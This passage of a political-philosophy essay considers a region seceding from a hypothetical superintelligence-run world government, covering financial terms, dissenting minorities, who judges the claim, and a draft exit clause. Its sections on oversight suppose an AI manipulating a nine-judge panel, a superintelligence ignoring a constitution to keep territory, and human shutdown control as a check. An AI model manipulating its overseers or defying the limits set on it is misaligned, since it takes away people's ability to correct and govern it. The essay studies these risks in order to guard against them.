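In the previous section's example, a tenth of R's money, or 6 billion dollars, saves 600,000 lives a year through cheap clinics. R's payment in the last year of the taper is also 6 billion, so R could stop the taper there and keep paying that amount each year, or 150 dollars per inhabitant, directly to the clinics. R would keep most of its money while continuing the payments that are hardest to justify ending. The authority would share responsibility for the clinics, since it would still have more than 2.9 trillion dollars a year, and it couldn't fairly blame R if it chose to cut them first.

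On these figures, a taper that levels off at 6 billion dollars is probably the fairest settlement. A region that left mainly to escape taxes would deserve harsher terms. Sam would similarly tax emigrants sooner if they leave for economic reasons than if they leave for political or cultural ones. R's willingness to pay would be good evidence that its complaint is about who governs it.

Agreed terms would also make threats to leave less useful. Sam warns that if rich groups can leave cheaply, they can use the threat to get their way in ordinary politics. R could gain little by threatening to leave over each year's budget if everyone knew leaving would cost it 330 billion dollars.

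R might prefer to pay a single sum at the start, so that the authority couldn't use a late instalment as an excuse to intervene. But R would probably have to borrow the money, and the authority might control all the large lenders.

### The people who voted to stay

If district D stays with the authority, about 6.7 million people who voted against leaving would still live in independent R. They would need the usual protections, including equal citizenship, fair courts, and the freedom to campaign for reunion.

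Maguire (2022), in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, defends a right of nations to secede but thinks a nation can lose its claim if it can't credibly guarantee fair treatment of minorities. He doesn't extend this right to religious groups, because he thinks a religious identity is too narrow for people outside the faith to share. A constitution that defined R as the homeland of people who reject machine rule would make 6.7 million citizens outsiders, much as an official creed would. R could avoid this by defining itself by its territory instead.

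Lister thinks guarantees like these are necessary but not enough, since every state owes them to its minorities anyway. He argues from Wellman's own premise that keeping separatists in a state against their will wrongs each of them as an individual. But the people who wanted to stay also belonged to a group that could govern itself, and the secession takes them out of it against their will. Wellman can't dismiss this as an ordinary political defeat, because the larger state could then dismiss the separatists' complaint in the same way.

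Lister's larger fear is population transfer, in which a secession leads a significant group to move to avoid living in one of the resulting states. Greece and Turkey forcibly exchanged populations in 1923, millions of people fled across the new border between India and Pakistan in 1947, and Serbs have been leaving Kosovo for years. No leading theorist of secession supports forced transfers, but Lister thinks some of their theories would make transfers almost inevitable, because every seceding region contains dissenters and new states often make life hard for them. Majority rule makes this worse, because separatists with a large enough majority can extend their border to take in valuable land whose inhabitants don't want to join.

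Lister would make moving voluntary and have the new state pay for it. R would help anyone who wanted to return to the authority's territory, and might buy their homes and businesses at pre-split prices if nobody else would. The authority would have to take them back as full members. R wouldn't have to make them as happy as they were before, because some of their disappointment is the kind that any losing voter has to accept. He also doesn't support Buchanan's suggestion that secessionists might have to compensate everybody whose property loses value, since government policies change property values all the time.

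R may be able to afford this. Suppose a tenth of the 6.7 million leave, each with one child or other non-voter. At an invented 20,000 dollars a person, moving these 1.34 million people would cost about 27 billion dollars, less than half of what R now pays into the fund each year. If half of the 6.7 million left, the bill would be about 134 billion, and R would lose nearly a fifth of its population. The risk of such a bill would discourage R's leaders from claiming districts that don't want to come.

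In Lister's view, who pays depends on why the region left:

- If R leaves by choice, R pays.
- If R leaves to escape a serious injustice, the authority pays, because its conduct made the split necessary. R would have to pay as well if it went on to mistreat the dissenters.
- If both sides agree to separate, both pay, because both have changed people's citizenship without asking each of them.

To support the last rule, Lister imagines that the United States gives Florida to Spain after both countries vote for it. Floridians who didn't consent would still have a complaint. He concludes that after an agreed separation, everyone should be able to keep whichever citizenship they prefer.

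Forced transfers seem less likely in R than in most of Lister's examples, because the authority could protect people and no hostile neighbour would drive them out. Voluntary departures might be much more common if staying in R meant giving up the best hospitals in the world. Lister doesn't count people who move only for a better living, but R would still lose them. R's government might be tempted to stop doctors from leaving, which would amount to imprisoning them. Sam argues that a country may sometimes tax its emigrants' income to recover large losses, but R would have a weak case for taxing people whom it had taken out of the authority against their will.

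Dual membership would spare many of them the choice. They could live in R under its laws while keeping the authority's passport, a vote in its elections and the right to return. Children too young to vote on independence could keep both memberships and decide as adults. But the authority might use its members in R as a reason to intervene. Russia gave passports to many people in South Ossetia and then cited the protection of its citizens when it went to war with Georgia in 2008. The agreement should therefore rule out intervention on that ground.

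Some people would want to move in the other direction. If only 1% of the authority's opponents elsewhere wanted to live in R, that would be 15 million people, more than a third of R's present population, and R couldn't admit them all. Lister sees no reason why Canada should pay French speakers elsewhere in the country to move to an independent Quebec, because Canada wouldn't have changed their citizenship. By the same reasoning, the authority wouldn't have to pay its opponents to move to R, though it should let them go.

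### Keeping what the authority made

After ten years, R would depend on things the authority had developed, such as vaccines, crop varieties, hospitals, and the software that runs its water supply. Sam argues that a state may claim back what it invested in people who leave. Some may have signed a contract to repay it, for instance in return for university training. Where nobody signed anything, he suggests that nearly everyone would have agreed to pay a fair price for schooling and clean water rather than go without. He also appeals to restitution, the principle that people who benefit at someone else's expense should compensate that person.

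Buchanan considered a simpler version of this argument in 1991 and worried that citizens have little say in what a state invests in them and often can't refuse it. That worry is serious in R, whose people voted against the arrangement. But R probably owes little for the past even if Sam is right, because each year it paid 60 billion dollars more than it received. The authority might charge R for the benefit of its cures instead of their cost. Cost is the better measure, because nobody could afford to pay the full benefit and leave a government that had saved many lives.

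Knowledge is the easiest thing to let R keep. R's factories can go on making a vaccine without reducing anyone else's supply, and it would be cruel to stop R's doctors from using treatments they already know. R also has a claim to the hospitals, because they stand on its land and it has paid more than its share into the fund that presumably built them. The two sides would have to divide any equipment that the authority could use elsewhere, perhaps by letting R buy it.

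New medicines are different, because R would be taking advantage of everyone else if it copied them without paying towards research. Suppose the authority spends 300 billion dollars a year on medical research. R would pay 1.5 billion in proportion to its population, or 6 billion at 2%, the same as its present share of the fund. It could afford either. The greater danger is that the authority, as the only seller, would set prices high enough to force R back. R should ask to pay what member regions with similar incomes pay.

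The authority could reasonably refuse to hand over copies of the superintelligence, or tools that would help someone engineer a virus. It should be more willing to share the software that runs R's water and power. R would need versions that it could operate and repair without permission, because otherwise the authority could still control R after it left by threatening to shut off its water or power.

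Rejecting the AI as a ruler doesn't commit R's people to rejecting everything it made, including its medicines, though some of them might think it hypocritical to take the medicines. Revolutionaries who depose a king usually go on using his roads. R's ministers could even ask the AI for advice on the budget without giving up their independence, as long as R could still write a budget on its own.

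## Who judges the claim, and should the rule be written in advance?

Someone has to decide whether R may leave, and even a generous settlement would last only if someone could also decide whether R and the authority were keeping to it. Under Buchanan's theory, a judge must determine whether the authority committed a serious injustice and whether R tried milder remedies first. Under Wellman's, a judge must estimate how well R could govern itself and how the remaining regions would manage without it. Beran's theory leaves less to judge, but someone still has to check that the votes were counted honestly and that R's leaders don't mean to oppress a district within R that can't itself secede.

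Neither R's people nor the authority is impartial. People who want independence tend to find injustices easily and to be optimistic about an independent R's budget. In the seventeenth century, John Locke discussed a similar quarrel between a people and a ruler they accuse of abusing his power. He thought the people should judge and that, if the ruler wouldn't accept any judge, they could only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant fight. R would quickly lose a fight, because the authority is far stronger.

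### A duty that only one party can keep

Today, a region with a claim-right to secede holds it against every government. The state it leaves must not stop it, and other states must not help to stop it. Support from those other states also makes the right useful. Serbia still refuses to recognise Kosovo, but Kosovo has governed itself since 2008 with the support of the United States and most of the European Union.

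Under a global authority, only one government exists to bear the duty. R would still have its right, just as a hostage has a right to go free even if only the kidnapper can respect it. But no outside government could protest on R's behalf, and the authority would decide for itself whether it had a duty. If it found that R had suffered no injustice or couldn't govern itself, it would conclude that it owed R nothing. In practice, R's claim-right would become a permission that the authority could grant or refuse.

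Individual people also have a duty not to help suppress a rightful secession, and in ordinary states they sometimes act on it. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A superintelligence wouldn't need soldiers, so only its own refusal could matter. Its makers could train it to let regions go, but the governing board that Forethought expects to control such an AI could change that instruction, so it would give regions little protection against the board.

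A different kind of right, which lawyers call a power, would help R more. A power is an ability to change legal relations by one's own act. A tenant who gives proper notice, for example, ends her lease whether or not her landlord agrees that she has good reasons for moving, and they can argue about the deposit afterwards. If R had a power to withdraw, the authority could still break the law and hold on to R, but it would no longer be the judge of whether R may leave. R could have such a legal power only if somebody had written the rule down.

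### Who else could judge?

A human court could judge claims about the past, since judges regularly decide whether a government broke an agreement or miscounted votes. It would do worse with forecasts because it would depend on the authority for data and analysis. It would also need R's trust. Quebec's government refused to argue its case before the Supreme Court of Canada in 1998, and Quebec nationalists had long complained that Ottawa chooses the judges.

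Even a respected court depends on others to act on its findings. In 1991 the European Community asked five presidents of national constitutional courts, led by Robert Badinter, to advise on which Yugoslav republics deserved recognition. In January 1992 they found that Slovenia and Macedonia met the conditions and that Croatia's protection of minorities still fell short. The member governments recognised Croatia within days but delayed recognising Macedonia for more than a year because Greece objected to its name.

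A mixed panel might be easier for both sides to accept. R could name three members and the authority three, and a lottery could choose three more from judges in other regions. Everyone outside R would lose money if R withdrew, but a few dollars a year each is too small a stake to disqualify a judge. A more serious problem is that a superintelligence might be able to persuade nine people of almost anything. The panel could require both sides to argue through human advocates, or give R an equally capable AI that the authority doesn't control, if one exists.

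The AI would be the best-informed judge, but its rulings against R would be weak evidence for the same reason that its forecasts would be. A well-designed AI may have no wish to keep R, but R's people would have to verify that, and if they trusted the AI that much, they would have less reason to leave.

The last option is a mechanical rule, for example that a region leaves if a majority votes for independence twice, three years apart. Applying it requires only counting votes, which ordinary people can check with paper ballots and observers from both sides. However, the rule would let a region leave in order to persecute a minority, and it ignores any dangerous laboratories in the region. It also suits choice theories better than remedial ones, because remedial theories depend on whether the region has suffered injustice, which a vote count can't establish.

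Someone who accepts Buchanan's moral view might still prefer a mechanical rule here, because a law that lets regions leave only after an injustice gives them little protection if the accused government decides whether one occurred. A sensible compromise is to decide by a count whether a region leaves, and to have a human panel hear a short list of objections.

### Overseeing a ruler that nobody can follow

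Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why ordinary oversight might fail. He argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He tests this with a superintelligence that has a limited job, such as checking compliance with treaties. Lower levels of government keep everything else, humans may override or dissolve the arrangement, and its mandate needs periodic renewal. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He judges the arrangement on six dimensions:

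| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what the ruler does | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The ruler does only what lower levels can't | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Institutional resilience | Government can carry on if the ruler breaks down | Fails, but better design might repair it |
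| Accountability | The ruler must explain itself and can face sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the ruler or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI could solve the first problem. The second is like a 200-page legal opinion that no amount of study would make clear. Under Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, for example by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials, but Rost thinks this can't work when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

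Subsidiarity fails because a limited mandate tends to grow. Legislatures hand over more tasks because the AI did the earlier ones well, emergencies give it a reason to exceed its powers, and the boundaries between the subjects it may and may not govern are vague. Rost proposes enforceable limits and an independent reviewer, though such a reviewer may be hard to find under a global authority. Institutional resilience fails because everything depends on a single system, so he suggests using several AIs that check one another.

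These failures also reinforce each other. Public justification, accountability and the ability to contest decisions normally work as separate checks. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, for example, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him. Under a superintelligence, all three checks depend on whether the overseers can evaluate what it does, so they weaken together if the overseers can't.

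Rost's standard is strict. A proposal fails if it falls short on any one of the six dimensions, and he admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy them all. His finding on legitimacy depends on the AI's reasoning being beyond human understanding. He concedes that if the reasoning were only hard to inspect, the legitimacy problem would be technical. Someone who judges governments purely by results might reject the test, but Rost answers that judging results also requires somebody who can measure them independently.

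His case explicitly excludes world government, so applying his findings to R is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because the global authority has a much wider mandate than the AI he describes, and R's people would have even fewer institutions of their own to oversee it.

### Could leaving be the missing check?

Rost suggests that non-domination might need a new basis, such as structural limits that prevent arbitrary interference however capable the ruler is. A right to leave could be one of those limits. An employee with another job offer can stand up to a bullying boss without understanding the company's accounts. Similarly, R's people could leave without evaluating the authority's decisions, because they would only need to know whether they wanted to keep living under it.

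A region that left would also make the authority easier to judge. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they otherwise would. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, because citizens could assess its record without understanding its reasoning. But they would need a credible idea of what life would be like without it, which is hard to get when it governs everybody. An independent R would offer an imperfect comparison, since R is unusual and the authority could sabotage it.

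None of this would help R if it needed permission to withdraw. Suppose an employee may resign only if her boss approves. Her right to resign doesn't protect her from him, because he can refuse when she needs to leave. By Pettit's definition, she is dominated even if he has approved every resignation so far.

A law that let R leave without permission would be an improvement, but the authority could still break it. R's freedom would then depend on the authority's willingness to obey, which is the kind of dependence Pettit objects to. Something else would have to restrain the authority, such as human control over its shutdown or other AIs that could enforce the exit rule against it. R could also protect itself a little by keeping its own power grid and payments system. Even then, leaving would be only a partial check, because the authority would be a vastly more powerful neighbour.

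### The case against exit clauses

Most constitutions protect a country's territory, and many scholars think they should not include a right to secede. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the standard argument in *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991). He accepts that secession is sometimes morally justified but thinks a constitution shouldn't provide for it. Democratic politics requires citizens to persuade each other, and a minority that can leave may not bother. It could leave whenever it loses, or threaten to do so until it gets its way, which would give it a veto over the majority. In a passage quoted by Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, he adds that everyday decisions would have much higher stakes. They report that most scholars share his view, which they set out to challenge.

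According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan replies that Sunstein overlooks the possibility of making a right to secede hard to use. The United States Constitution allows amendments but requires supermajorities in Congress and among the states. Supermajorities and waiting periods could similarly discourage hasty exits and threats to leave while still allowing secession.

Such hurdles reduce the value of a threat to leave, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose R saves the 60 billion dollars a year that it pays into the fund, but loses the authority's services, which it values at 45 billion. Leaving would be worth 15 billion a year to R and would cost the fund 60 billion, so R could demand a large discount for staying. Now suppose R must pay 330 billion over its first ten years of independence and 6 billion a year after that. It would be 180 billion worse off after ten years,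 then gain 9 billion a year and break even in the thirtieth year. Politicians who only wanted a discount couldn't make a convincing threat, though people who objected to being governed by a machine might still think independence was worth the money.

Huysmans and Crombez study clauses of this kind, which allow exit but impose a burden such as a penalty or a notice period. They think such clauses might reduce violent secession.

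Sunstein's objection is weaker for R than for a region of an ordinary democracy. He wants minorities to stay and argue, but R has half of one per cent of the votes, and there may be little to argue about if the AI decides most things. If the world's voters still set taxes and priorities, however, two hundred regions that kept threatening to leave could make the authority ungovernable.

Wayne Norman goes further than Buchanan and argues that it is better to bring disputes over secession under constitutional law. There is some evidence that clarity helps. Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg (2019) found that ambiguous constitutions let secessionist movements gain support and lead to more violence, but don't improve the movements' chances of success. Catalonia and Iraqi Kurdistan fit this pattern. The finding doesn't show that constitutions should allow exit, since a clear ban is also unambiguous. Drafters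 may also avoid the subject in countries where conflict is already likely, so the risk of conflict could partly explain the ambiguity.

An exit clause could also persuade regions to join. Buchanan pointed out that independent states may hesitate to form a union when nobody knows how it will work, and a way out limits their risk. R's people faced that choice at the founding, with far more uncertainty than usual. If a guaranteed exit had won over slightly more than 3.6 million of R's 13.6 million opponents, about a quarter, a majority in R would have favored joining. R would then have been a willing member, and the authority would have had no complaint about annexation to answer.

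The timing of the rule matters because nobody at the founding knows which regions will want to leave, whereas an authority that writes the rule later can choose a threshold that stops a particular region. The Soviet constitution gave each republic a right to secede but no procedure for doing it. Moscow wrote one in April 1990, weeks after Lithuania declared independence. It required the support of two-thirds of a republic's whole electorate, a transition of up to five years and the approval of the Soviet congress.

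### Three existing texts

Ethiopia's 1995 constitution has the most explicit right to secede of any in force. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for direct democracy at the regional level* quotes Article 39, which gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an "unconditional right to self-determination, including the right to secession". Under the text that ICT Policy Africa reproduces, two-thirds of the members of the group's legislative council must approve the demand, the federal government must hold a referendum within three years, and a majority must vote to leave. The government then transfers its powers to the council, and a law governs the division of assets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ethiopia as an example of Buchanan's hurdles, with two supermajorities and a waiting period, but Article 39 requires only one supermajority, and the three years are a deadline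 for the government.

The right to secede in Article 39 of Ethiopia's constitution is less unconditional than it looks, because the federal government must organise the vote, hand over its powers and divide the assets. The article provides no remedy if the government fails to do so. Disputes about secession go to the House of the Federation, whose members represent all of Ethiopia's peoples, so most of those deciding would come from groups that are staying. No group has used the article to leave. Ethiopians have used a milder right, described in the Ethiopian Embassy's *State Structure*, which lets a people within an existing state form its own state in the federation after a two-thirds vote in its council and a referendum within a year. The Sidama did this after a vote in 2019. This fits Skoutaris's (2024) observation that constitutions are much more reluctant to recognise a right to leave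 a federation than a right to rearrange it.

Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a member state decides to leave by following its own constitution and then notifies the other members. The two sides negotiate terms. If they reach no agreement, membership ends two years after the notice, unless the departing state and all the other members agree to extend the period. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020 after three extensions. Its Supreme Court had ruled that Parliament must authorise the notice, so the departing state's own judges decided what its constitution required for leaving.

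The deadline stops the remaining members from keeping a state in by stalling, but it gives them an advantage in negotiations, because the departing state usually has more to lose from leaving without a deal. Article 50 is also easier to obey than an exit clause for R would be. Britain already had an army, courts and a tax office, and the EU couldn't have forced it to stay.

The United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause, although its drafters accepted that a member might withdraw in exceptional circumstances. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, let members leave on two years' notice, and Japan, Germany and Italy did so in the 1930s. Indonesia announced its withdrawal from the UN in January 1965 after Malaysia, which it refused to recognise, took a seat on the Security Council. In September 1966 Indonesia said it would resume cooperation. The General Assembly treated the episode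 as a pause, so Indonesia returned without applying for admission.

| Text | Who decides to leave | What the centre must do | If the centre does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, Article 39 | Two-thirds of the group's council, then a majority of voters | Hold the referendum, transfer powers, divide assets | No remedy in the article |
| EU treaty, Article 50 | The member state, under its own constitution | Negotiate terms | Membership ends after two years |
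| UN Charter | No procedure | No stated duty | Open to dispute |

Indonesia's case is some evidence for leaving the rule ambiguous, since the Charter has no rule on withdrawal and this made it easy for Indonesia to return without embarrassment. But the United Nations had no means of keeping Indonesia and no claim to its territory. If a global authority also lacked a rule, the stronger side would probably decide the question in its own favour. Article 50 is the best model for R because it sets an automatic result if talks fail.

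### Founding terms that expire

Forethought proposes another way to avoid permanent mistakes. It says that if the first AGI project might become a world government, its founders should adopt explicitly temporary terms and bind themselves to renegotiate them after a set number of years. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964 and got permanent ones in the 1970s. Designing a good world government is very hard, and Forethought expects people to do it better later, with more thought and the help of advanced AI.

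The AI advising on the new terms would have a conflict of interest if it also ran the government. A larger problem arises if the negotiators don't agree. If the temporary terms continue until replaced, whoever benefits from them has no reason to compromise, and the terms may become permanent. If they lapse, the world might suddenly lose its courts and its protection against dangerous weapons.

An exit right could solve this. If the talks failed, the authority would continue, but any region could leave under rules fixed at the start. The authority would therefore have a reason to offer terms that regions want to accept. Sudan's 2005 peace agreement worked somewhat like this. It gave the south six years of self-government followed by a vote, and in 2011 nearly 99% chose independence. South Sudan fell into civil war within three years, so a good exit rule doesn't ensure that a region can govern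 itself. Foreign governments also backed Sudan's agreement, and R's wouldn't have that support.

### A draft clause

The following clause is a new draft for the invented case, and no existing constitution contains it. It combines an automatic exit like that of Article 50 with a confirming vote and a narrow right to object.

1. A territory that had its own government at the founding may give notice to leave if a majority of its voters choose independence on a ballot that names it plainly. Its founding border applies, and every adult who has lived there for five years may vote.
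2. The region votes again three to five years later. In the meantime, it negotiates terms with the authority, which helps it train the officials it would need. If the second vote fails, the region must wait ten years before trying again.
3. If the second vote succeeds, the region becomes independent one year later without any further act by the authority.
4. A district where a majority votes to stay in the second vote remains under the authority, unless losing it would make the region unable to govern itself.
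5. If negotiations fail, the region's net payments fall over ten years to a tenth of their old level. Its people may keep both citizenships, and the authority may inspect facilities that could produce weapons of mass death.
6. The authority may object only that a vote was unfair, that the new government won't protect basic rights, or that inspection can't contain a danger to everyone. It must prove this before independence to a mixed panel of nine human judges. If the panel upholds an objection, it must state what would satisfy it. An undecided objection fails.
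7. A region that proves a serious injustice to the panel may leave a year later without a second vote.
8. Nobody may change this clause for a region without a majority vote there.

The residence rule in the first article prevents either side from bringing in new voters shortly before a ballot. Forethought similarly worries that a country might gain power after AGI by creating digital citizens, and proposes fixed voting weights. Restricting the electorate is simpler for a regional vote.

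R's vote to leave would satisfy the first article if its ballot named independence. The second vote could take place in the thirteenth year after the founding, and independence could follow in the fourteenth. If the same people voted again and one in six of those who had chosen to leave changed their minds, the vote would be tied and R would stay. District D would probably remain under the authority even if it contained R's only ports, since a right of passage would normally protect R.

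The authority's strongest objection would concern weapons. If the authority proved to the panel that inspections couldn't contain the danger, the panel might let it keep a few powers over R, as in a partial withdrawal, instead of keeping R entirely.

A remedial theorist would object that the clause lets R leave a government that has treated it well. That's true, and a region with a trustworthy outside judge might not need such a permissive rule. But the clause allows some unnecessary departures to avoid a worse error, in which the authority mistreats a region and then rules that it hasn't.

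The third article is the clause's weakest point, because a constitution's wording can't force a superintelligence to give up territory. But the article would fix the day on which the authority had to stop collecting R's taxes, so people who couldn't follow the AI's reasoning would still recognise a breach. That might help other regions object together, especially those where many of the other 1.5 billion opponents live. Their objections would restrain the authority only if those regions had some power over it, such as control of its shutdown.

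R also has no such clause, because the founders in the invented case never wrote one. If the authority offered one now, it would already know how R had voted and could set the requirements to suit itself, as Moscow did in 1990. R should therefore insist that the vote it has already held count as the first of the two votes, and that the second need only a simple majority.
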